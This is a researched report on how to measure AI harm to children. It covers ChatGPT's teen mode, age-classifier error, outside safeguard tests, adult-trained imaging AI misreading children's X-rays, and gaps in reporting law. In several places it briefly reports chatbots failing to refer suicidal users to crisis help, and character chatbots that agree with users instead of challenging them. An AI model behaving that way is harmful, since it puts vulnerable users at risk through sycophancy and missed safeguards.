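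A separate figure for teenagers would count those who told ChatGPT about suicidal plans, but it would still not be a rate of harm. Many would have had the plans anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The number of poor replies would measure harm more closely, but OpenAI published only the relative change for ordinary use. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant reply a week, the first would leave 42,000 poor replies a week and the second 4,200. The hard tests don't show which is closer, since OpenAI chose cases that tend to provoke bad replies and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

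### Deciding who is a teenager

To calculate rates by age, OpenAI has to know how old its users are, but some teenagers give a false age. In January 2026 the company said it would place minors in an under-18 mode automatically, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. A machine learning model predicts each user's age from the age they state, how long the account has existed, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says that these predictions can change over time, and that an adult wrongly classified as a minor can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

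Mistakes in predicting age tend to make the harm rates of teenagers and adults look more alike. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 5% of them teenagers. In one month it harms 0.3% of teenagers and 0.1% of adults. The age classifier correctly identifies 80% of teenagers (its sensitivity) and 95% of adults (its specificity).

| | Classified as teenagers | Classified as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Actual teenagers | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
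| Actual adults | 4,750,000 | 90,250,000 |
| Teenagers harmed | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Adults harmed | 4,750 | 90,250 |
| Rate of harm | 0.191% | 0.102% |

The company would conclude that teenagers face 1.9 times the risk of adults, when the true ratio is 3. Most of the error comes from adults whom the classifier mistakes for teenagers. It misclassifies only 5% of adults, but adults so outnumber teenagers that they make up more than half of the users it labels as teenagers. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would increase the measured ratio only to 2.0, while raising the specificity to 99% would increase it to 2.6.

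A company may prefer to treat doubtful cases as minors to protect teenagers, but this makes teenagers' risk harder to measure. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, the classifier would miss few teenagers, but the measured ratio would fall to 1.5. The company could avoid this problem by using a stricter cut-off for its statistics than for its safeguards.

If the company knew how often its classifier was wrong, it could also correct the result. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of real teenagers among users classified as teenagers, and *p*<sub>0</sub> their share among users classified as adults. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> are the measured rates of harm in the two groups, the true difference in risk between teenagers and adults is

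(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>).

In the example, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 45.7% and *p*<sub>0</sub> is 1.1%, so the formula gives 0.2 percentage points, the true difference between 0.3% and 0.1%. To estimate the two shares, the company would need to check the real ages of a random sample of users. Appeals through Persona are a poor substitute because they come from adults who want the teen restrictions removed, while a 15-year-old whom the system misclassifies as an adult has little reason to correct it.

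The correction also assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to harm, which is doubtful when it infers age from conversation topics and activity times. If the classifier still identifies 80% of teenagers overall but only half of those who are harmed, perhaps because their conversations resemble those of distressed adults, the measured ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.3. If it instead misclassifies 20% of harmed adults as teenagers, the ratio rises to 4.1 and overstates the risk. The company would have to check ages separately among users with signs of harm to find out which was happening.

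People prone to psychosis are harder to identify than teenagers because a company usually learns of the tendency only when symptoms appear in a conversation. It can count the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but not the vulnerable people who use the chatbot without developing symptoms, so it cannot calculate what proportion of vulnerable users develop them.

### What OpenAI has published about teenagers

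OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, announced an expansion of the chatbot's under-18 mode. OpenAI turns the mode on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. The mode limits harmful content, reminds users to take breaks and encourages them to work through homework instead of copying answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, including signs of self-harm and, since August, eating disorders.

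OpenAI also promised to "measure and publish" what it learned. It had already added tests of teen safety to its system cards, the documents that describe each model. These tests cover difficult cases about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, so they can show whether a new model responds better than the last, but not how many teenagers have such conversations.

The first report on teenagers' use came on 7 October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Teenagers in the new mode sent more messages about education.

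The average is a poor guide to the heaviest users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours on a given day, they would add 3.6 minutes to the average for everyone, nearly a quarter of the 15 minutes. Among five million teenagers, that 2% would be 100,000 people. It would be more useful to know what these users talk about, and whether signs of suicidal planning or emotional reliance are more common among them.

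The result for break reminders lacks a comparison group. Someone who has been chatting for an hour may be about to stop anyway, so some conversations would have ended within five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random sample of eligible conversations and comparing how soon the conversations in each group ended.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This figure has a similar limitation, because it also counts a teenager who, in the same week, asks for help with algebra and describes a plan to stop eating.

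The October figures that Geo News reports don't cover suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional reliance, the three problems OpenAI had measured for all users a year earlier. They also leave open several questions that Torney and Radesky raised in August in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*: how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one.

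Surveys from outside the company can supply part of the denominator. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that 64% of 1,458 American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Scientific American reports that 59% of teenagers in the same survey used ChatGPT. Another study used a parental monitoring app on the phones of nearly 6,500 children. Milton's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots* reports that 50% of those aged 15 to 17 used a chatbot on their phone, as did 42% of those aged 13 and 14, 21% of those aged 10 to 12 and 9% of those aged 8 and 9. The app's figures for teenagers may be lower than the survey's because it did not cover laptops, or because monitored children behave differently.

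The app data also show that some chatbot users are 8 years old, although ChatGPT for Teens is meant for ages 13 to 17. If an 8-year-old uses ChatGPT on an account that gives an older age, OpenAI will count the child as a teenager or an adult. The "teenager" category also leaves out whether a user is in crisis, so a survey of how many teenagers use ChatGPT doesn't show how many of them were in crisis when they used it.

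### Outside tests of the teen safeguards

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers ran one round in July and early August 2026, before the new teen mode started, and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterwards. They reported their results on 7 October, the same day OpenAI released its figures on teen use.

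Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. However, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five severe harms the institute considers most important. Some results were worse than before the launch. Testing before and after the launch is better than testing once, but OpenAI also updates its underlying models, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause a change between August and October.

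The most serious finding was that parent accounts received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager says. If that is right, the alerts would work worst for a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

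OpenAI replied that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work. The company said that linked accounts and alerts can take hours to become active, for reasons of security and scale, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.

A dozen accounts are enough to show that alerts are unreliable under the test conditions. If each account had a 22% chance of triggering an alert, all 12 would fail to trigger one only about 5% of the time. But OpenAI disputes whether those conditions resemble ordinary use, and testing more new accounts would not resolve that. The institute could settle most of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and when each conversation took place. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links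 the accounts because a child seems suicidal may have no working alerts until the next day.

The institute also tested age prediction by registering accounts as adults and using them over many days. ChatGPT never moved them into teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This is good evidence that telling ChatGPT one's age in a chat may not be enough to trigger teen mode, but weaker evidence about how many real teenagers the system misses. If the testers were adults, their activity times and other habits may have looked like an adult's, and the model may have been right to classify them as adults.

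The institute receives funding from the technology industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. OpenAI lists Common Sense Media among the organisations it works with. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, so favouritism towards OpenAI is not an obvious concern.

Outside tests and company data can be combined to estimate how many teenagers the safeguards fail. Testers can send identical messages from a teenager's account and an adult's, which separates the effect of the safeguards from differences in what teenagers and adults say. The company knows how often teenagers have conversations that call for those safeguards. If 15,000 teenagers in a week needed a crisis referral and ChatGPT missed a quarter of them, 3,750 would go without one. This estimate would hold only if the count and the miss rate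 covered the same kind of conversation, and testers' prompts may be harder or easier than what teenagers usually write.

### Estimating a trend from public figures

Isaak Mengesha and colleagues tried this kind of calculation for the whole United States in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. They estimated, for 2024 and for 2025, in how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so they calculated it from other figures.

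They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who are American, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots to include competitors' users. For January 2024, that gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million people. By December 2025, the estimate was about 243 million. They then assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's estimate for its own users. They took the share of poor responses from OpenAI's hard tests, which suggested about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

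| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Poor responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into four categories according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising. They call this trend "Mitigating" because more people were exposed but each conversation was less likely to go badly. The label can be misleading on its own, since the number of poor responses rose by 1.6 million, and the researchers warn that it does not measure the absolute scale of harm. When they allowed for errors in their estimates, the probability was 58.6% that the trend was "Mitigating" and 9.8% that it was "Escalating", meaning that harm per conversation was rising too. Otherwise, the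 trend was unclassifiable.

The direction of the trend is more credible than the totals. The totals apply failure rates from deliberately difficult tests to ordinary conversations, although OpenAI says the tests do not represent such conversations. If ordinary failure rates were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 and 400,000 poor responses, but the trend would be the same. The estimate of exposure uses a single measurement from October 2025, so it triples only because the number of users triples. It cannot show whether people became more likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot.

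Yearly totals also don't show how the number of poor responses changed during 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, the weekly number kept rising until July and then dropped sharply. By December it was about 29,000, slightly below the 31,000 of January 2024, although the chatbot had seven times as many users. The improvement therefore came entirely from the model updates in the last five months of the year.

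The researchers acknowledge that their method treats all ages and platforms alike. Splitting the totals by age group makes the danger for teenagers easy to see. In the invented example below, teenagers have a tenth of the conversations each year.

| | Poor responses in 2024 | Poor responses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 240,000 of 400,000 (60%) | 900,000 of 1.2 million (75%) |
| Adults | 2.16 million of 3.6 million (60%) | 3.1 million of 10.8 million (29%) |
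| Everyone | 2.4 million of 4 million (60%) | 4 million of 12 million (33%) |

The totals match the published estimate, so the overall trend is still "Mitigating". But the trend for teenagers is "Escalating", because they had three times as many conversations and a larger share of those conversations went badly.

This could happen if teenagers used different products. Mengesha and colleagues note that Character.AI and similar services are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. Character.AI, the largest, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The calculation assumes that Character.AI's responses improved as much as ChatGPT's, but no published figure supports this. The assumption also covers more users each year, because ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Google's Gemini, the second most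 used, had published no comparable figure on suicidal conversations by May 2026. The researchers suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately, which would require data from those companies.

### Why companies see conversations but seldom outcomes

If a teenager tells ChatGPT that she plans to kill herself and then never logs in again, OpenAI can record the conversation and when it happened, but it can't tell from her silence whether she died, went into hospital, recovered or switched to another chatbot. OpenAI had Adam Raine's conversations, but it was his parents who publicly connected them with his death, in a lawsuit.

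Some users come back and describe what happened, which gives the company partial information about outcomes. These users are not typical, because users who died cannot return and those who blame the chatbot for a breakdown may avoid it. A company that judged its safeguards by what returning users wrote could therefore overestimate how well those safeguards work.

The Danish psychiatric records, by contrast, identify who was ill but give little information about chatbot use. To combine the two kinds of information, as the American health plans did for vaccines, someone would have to link consenting users' accounts to their medical records, or follow a sample of users over time and ask about their health. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents would be hard to recruit for either kind of study.

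Companies also have conflicting incentives when it comes to looking for harm. The Decoder notes that OpenAI faces pressure to grow quickly and turn users into paying customers. It also has legal reasons to improve its safeguards. It launched the teen mode while facing several lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). But those lawsuits can also make it risky to publish a high rate of suicidal conversations among teenagers, since a plaintiff could use the figure to argue that the company knew about the danger.

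These pressures may have influenced which figures OpenAI chose to publish. Geo News reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. Two months later, OpenAI published figures on minutes of use per day and responses to break reminders. These help it respond to an accusation of addictive design, but do little to help it respond to the claims about suicide in the lawsuits it faces.

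Better detection can also make a company look worse because, as in the Danish clinics, finding a larger share of cases raises the count even if the harm stays the same. A company that stops looking for cases will report a lower rate, so a published rate is hard to interpret without the classifier's error rates and the dates of any changes in the company's method.

A company that discloses risks to its users can look more harmful in incident counts than one that publishes nothing. OpenAI's October 2025 statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts has an entry in the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count relevant harms in the database, they found two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from the OpenAI entry and one other, about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

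## Medical AI devices used on children

A hospital that uses AI to read an X-ray can often find out later whether the reading was right, which a chatbot company can seldom do with a conversation. The United States also regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, so companies generally need the FDA's authorisation to sell it and must report deaths and serious injuries to the agency. Diagnostic software is therefore the use of AI most similar to medicines, and it has the same gap in evidence, because makers often left children out of the tests before sale.

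### How many devices have evidence from children

*US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the FDA's documents for 876 AI devices authorised by March 2024 and found 149 with labels that covered under-18s. The makers of 28 of these had included children in the data they used to check the software's accuracy, and the makers of 22 had used only adults. The documents for the other 99 did not make clear whether children were included, so the share checked on children could be from 19% to 85%. The FDA does not require makers to give this information.

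*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of the 952 devices listed by November 2024 had labels that specified ages under 18. Another 102 had labels for "all ages", or for adults and children in general terms. Together these make 144, close to Brewster's 149, so the count of 42 is probably lower mainly because it uses a narrower definition of a paediatric label. None of the 102 listed a registered clinical trial that would show whether children took part.

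The labels of 565 devices, about 60%, did not mention age. A doctor who uses one of these devices on a baby isn't clearly going outside the label, whereas a doctor who gives a baby a drug authorised only for adults is. Zapotoczny and colleagues point out that the rules for device labels, unlike those for drug labels, have no provisions on children. The FDA's device centre also counts everyone under 22 as paediatric. Of the 116 devices with specific age ranges that count as paediatric under this definition, 74 are only for people aged 18 or over.

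Independent studies of medical AI rarely report how products perform for different subgroups. Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* describes a review of 545 studies that tested 252 commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 of the studies, covering 52 products, gave demographic details and analysed subgroups.

Developers who want to include children have little public data to work with. A study of more than 200 public collections of medical images found that a third of the data had no age information. In the rest, 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026). Children get about 4% of the scans in American healthcare. The ratio of adult to child images ranges from 6 to 1 in ultrasound to 317 to 1 in CT.

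An earlier version of the same study, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), found eight collections that reused images from sources that had recorded patients' ages. All eight left out the ages, so nobody who trains a model on them can check its accuracy by age.

### What happens when adult software reads children's X-rays

Erdman and colleagues tested the effect of this gap by training neural networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They trained one model on each of four collections made up mostly of adults, and for each model chose the cut-off that best separated enlarged hearts from normal ones in that collection. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam, so every positive result was a false alarm.

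The models raised more false alarms the younger the children were (correlation −0.93), regardless of which dataset they were trained on. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a blog post by Lu, Hua and Erdman about the study, reports an error rate as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1. Among healthy adults, the models showed no consistent pattern by age.

The likely cause is anatomy. A heart normally takes up less than 50% of the width of an adult's chest, but up to 60% of a newborn's. A model that has learned adult proportions will therefore tend to flag a healthy newborn's heart as enlarged if it takes up 55% of the chest's width. Adjusting the contrast of the children's images did not solve the problem. None of the children had an enlarged heart, so the experiment can't show how many the models would miss. The team also built its own models instead of testing a product on sale.

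Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial product that its maker intended for people aged 19 and over. They ran it on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under from a South Korean hospital and compared its findings with a radiologist's. The table leaves out enlarged hearts, because doctors use different standards for them in young children. The counts for each age group are approximate because they come from published percentages.

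| Age | X-rays | Software wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 759 | 194 | 26% |
| 3 to 18 | 1,514 | 44 | 3% |
| All | 2,273 | 238 | 10% |

For patients aged 3 and over, the software was about as accurate as its maker reports for adults. The problem was almost entirely in the youngest group, and the overall figure of 10% describes neither group well. The published results imply that the software detected only about half of the abnormal X-rays in children aged 0 to 2, compared with 86% in older patients. In one healthy four-month-old girl, it mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in infancy, for diseased lung. The real error rates may be higher, because the radiologist saw the software's findings before making a final decision and may sometimes have deferred to them.

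*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the same product on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Germany. The software raised false alarms on 26% of normal X-rays at ages 2 to 6 and 10% at ages 7 to 14. It scores each finding from 0 to 100 and flags those above 15, a cut-off chosen for adults. Raising the cut-off to 44.5 reduced false alarms across all the children from 18% to 8% of normal X-rays, but the software then missed 20% of abnormal X-rays, up from 12.5%.

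Other products have similar problems, so a hospital can't assume that software trained on adults will work well in children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran such software on children's scans. All but two reported worse performance than in adults. The exceptions tested a tool for assessing thyroid growths and one for outlining organs before radiotherapy. Tools for finding small growths in the lung detected 68% to 100% of them in adults but 26% to 68% in children. In one of the lung studies, the children's growths were on average about half as wide as the adults', which partly explains the difference.

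Results reported separately for children can still hide a problem in the youngest. Shin and colleagues' software detected 66 of 67 collapsed lungs in patients up to age 18. In a later study by the same team, described by Laborie and colleagues, it detected only half of the collapsed lungs in children aged two or under, though that figure may rest on very few cases. Choosing a new cut-off for children raised that detection rate only to 60%.

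### Who reports a device failure, and what counts as one

After a device goes on sale, reports of harm go into the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must by law report certain events, while individual doctors can choose to. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

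The report classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It also has fields for the date and place, the reporter's occupation, the manufacturer and the product, along with a written account of what happened.

This system works reasonably well for a hip implant that breaks, but a wrong prediction is harder to recognise as a failure. Suppose software gives a child an 80% chance of pneumonia and the child turns out not to have it. The software may have worked perfectly, because about one in five children given an 80% chance should turn out not to have the disease. If it gives the same 80% to 100 children and only 30 have pneumonia, its estimates are clearly too high. But that error is visible only when all 100 results are looked at together, and MAUDE collects reports about single events.

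Many errors also cause no injury that a company would have to report. If software flags a healthy baby's heart as enlarged and an ultrasound shows it is normal, the family has been worried needlessly and the hospital has done an unnecessary scan. After several such false alarms, the doctor may decide the software is useless. Babic and colleagues note that doctors may simply ignore such a tool, since poor usefulness is not ordinarily a reportable problem.

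A missed disease is more dangerous, but it may be discovered only when the patient gets worse. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a normal result from a heart-scan analysis in January 2019 and later developed serious chest pain. Another scan showed that the first result had been wrong, and the company reported an injury. It then traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. When a person and a program both contribute to a diagnosis, the database doesn't show which one made the error.

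### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of them. One identifies microbes in patient samples (319 reports), and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275 reports). Neither is for radiology, although about three quarters of authorised AI devices are.

These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips, and its maker may be unusually careful about reporting. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so a rate of reports per use cannot be calculated. Of the 943 reports, 857 concerned malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both reports of deaths indicated that the device was not to blame.

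Reports on AI devices also had more missing information than reports on other devices.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

For the second row, the paper's own counts give 65% for AI devices, not 73%, but this is still well above the figure for other devices. Babic and colleagues did not measure how often the patient's age was missing, so their analysis doesn't show how many reports concerned children.

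Most AI devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for reports on 903 devices and found them for only 52. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903, and 29 of those 43 had no report in MAUDE. The researchers matched reports to devices by name, so they may have missed some, but most of the problems serious enough for a recall were probably discovered in some other way. A device with no reports may therefore be safe, rarely used, or faulty in a way nobody has reported.

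### Measuring accuracy during use

The alternative to waiting for someone to report a failure is to measure how often a device is right in each age group. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months and that regulators ask for results by demographic group. The hospital stores the software's answer with the patient's age, adds the correct answer (which engineers call a *label*) when it becomes known, and compares the two answers. This is simple in principle, but labels are hard to obtain.

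Some predictions take a long time to check. A radiologist can check a model's reading of an X-ray the same day, but a prediction that a child will develop heart failure within a year takes a year to check. If the company updates the software every three months, the results will describe a version that hospitals stopped using months earlier.

Hospitals never collect other labels, and the missing ones are not random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 babies have an enlarged heart, the software flags 15 of them, and only flagged babies get an ultrasound scan. The hospital will find 15 cases and conclude that the software caught them all. To estimate how many cases the software misses, the hospital would also have to scan some unflagged babies, and a random sample of them would be enough.

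Treatment makes software seem less accurate when it predicts something that doctors can prevent. Suppose it warns that 100 children are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 30 cases. Only 10 children develop sepsis, so the warnings appear to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If doctors acted on fewer of the warnings about adults, the software would seem more accurate in adults than in children even if it predicted sepsis equally well at all ages. A hospital can avoid this by running the software for a while without showing doctors the warnings, but no patient benefits from them during that time. Software that diagnoses a collapsed lung from an X-ray does not have this problem, because the lung has already collapsed.

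### How many children a hospital needs

Small numbers are a problem even when the labels are perfect. Suppose software detects 90% of collapsed lungs in adults but only 80% in children. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the adult rate, which the hospital already knows, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the children's rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of children with a collapsed lung that the hospital needs is

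*n* = [1.96 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]<sup>2</sup> / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

which comes to about 86.

The German hospital in Agarwal and colleagues' study took 16 months to collect X-rays of 958 children, only two of whom had a collapsed lung. At that rate, it would need about 57 years to reach 86 cases. The software detected both collapsed lungs, but a detection rate of 100% based on two children has a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 100%. Shin and colleagues' hospital had 67 X-rays showing a collapsed lung in three months and could reach 86 in about four, although some may have been repeat X-rays of the same child. A separate estimate for children under three would take longer.

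Making more comparisons increases the number of cases needed for each one. If the hospital tests eight kinds of finding in four age groups, the Bonferroni correction for 32 comparisons raises that number from 86 to about 165. Repeating the tests every month would raise it further.

Large differences in false alarms are much easier to detect, because healthy children are plentiful. Suppose software wrongly flags 10% of healthy adults but 50% of healthy babies, as in the worst result for enlarged hearts. If a hospital ran it on X-rays of ten healthy babies, there would be an 83% chance of at least four false alarms, compared with about 1% if the true rate were 10%. Even a small hospital could therefore detect a failure this large by testing the software on X-rays it already has, before using it on patients.

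For rarer problems, hospitals have to combine their results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that a review published in August 2026 recommends shared registries and evaluation by age. Hospitals could measure accuracy without sharing images if each sent the number of diseased and healthy children in each age group and how many of each the software got wrong. They would also have to record the software's version and cut-off, because a hospital that raised the cut-off from 15 to 44.5 would have fewer false alarms and more missed cases than one that kept it at 15.

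### The FDA's request for comment

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. Stanford HAI (2025), an AI institute, and researchers at two other universities submitted a response about chatbots used for mental health. Some of these chatbots avoid regulation because their makers market them as "wellness" products or state that they do not give medical advice. A maker does not have to report to MAUDE if its chatbot is not legally a medical device.

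Stanford HAI explains that accuracy is also harder to measure for these chatbots than for software that detects a physical problem such as an abnormal heartbeat. Researchers usually measure depression and suicidal thoughts by asking people to rate their own symptoms, and even hospital admissions depend partly on social circumstances. Stanford HAI recommends that companies disclose how they test their chatbots and that the government appoint an independent evaluator. It also wants researchers to have access to the public version, because the version companies offer to developers can behave differently.

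In a March 2026 paper, Zapotoczny and colleagues propose that the FDA standardise how labels give ages, and require or strongly encourage makers of devices for "all ages" to report how well the devices work in children. If there is too little evidence from children before sale, a maker could commit to collecting it afterwards and extend the label later.

The studies published in 2026 cannot show whether the FDA's request has improved monitoring, because their data end before it. Zapotoczny and colleagues used the FDA's device list from November 2024, and Ren and colleagues used reports up to August 2024.

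## What the law requires companies to report

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on companion chatbots requires a company to report that its chatbot harms 14-year-olds more often than adults, even if the company's own data show this. The AI Act requires reports of individual serious incidents, and California requires a yearly total that combines all ages. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide figures for each age group. This was a one-off order, and the agency expects to publish its findings in 2027.

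### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets into a school. Article 72, the closest the Act comes to active surveillance, requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Providers could use the data to compare age groups, but the article doesn't require them to do so or to publish the results.

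*Article 73* of the EU AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes an outcome such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The Act does not limit this to physical health, so a psychotic episode that puts a user in hospital could qualify. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died.

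The condition about cause weakens the reporting requirement when the harm is psychological. An AI provider that learns of a user's suicide could argue that depression was the likely cause, so the provider doesn't have to report it. American drug companies, by contrast, must report serious and unexpected adverse events whether or not they think the drug was responsible.

Articles 72 and 73 will not apply to most chatbots, because an ordinary chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the articles' starting date, but an amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

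Article 55 is more relevant to a product like ChatGPT. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) describes these as very advanced models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty. A voluntary code of practice covers it, and counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health. The code gives companies 15 days to report such harm and asks them to identify the victim or affected group. OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

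If a 14-year-old died after months of conversations with ChatGPT and OpenAI suspected a link, the AI Office should therefore learn of the death, and perhaps the victim's age. To tell whether 14-year-olds were at greater risk than adults, it would also need the number of users in each group and a comparable count of harms. Harms that are common but individually less serious might go unreported. For example, thousands of teenagers might start skipping meals on a chatbot's advice without any of them being hospitalized.

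The duty under Article 55 also falls on the company that provides the model. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may have no such duty, and the model's provider may never find out how the app's users fared.

Article 85 lets anyone, including users and their families, complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. A mother whose son was harmed would have to allege a breach of the law, not just an injury. The authority must consider complaints when it supervises the market, but the article does not require it to count them by the age of the person harmed.

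### California's yearly count of crisis notices

California has the most specific reporting duty for chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report with three items:

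- the number of times in the previous calendar year that the operator issued a notice referring a user to a crisis service
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The required information does not include age or the number of users. Operators cannot add these figures to the report, because it "shall include only" the listed information. The office will post data from the reports on its website, so the public will see a total for each company but no rate for any age group.

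Many operators could count notices separately for known minors and for everyone else. The same law requires them to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, so they need some way to mark those accounts. Reporting the number of notices and users in each group would add four numbers to the report. Teenagers who give a false age would still be counted in the wrong group.

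Even a breakdown by age would not measure harm, because the law requires companies to count how often a safeguard worked. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One shows a crisis notice in 950 of them and the other in 600. The first company will report the higher number, although it missed 50 conversations and the second missed 400. A company whose chatbot encouraged suicide and never referred anyone for help would report zero.

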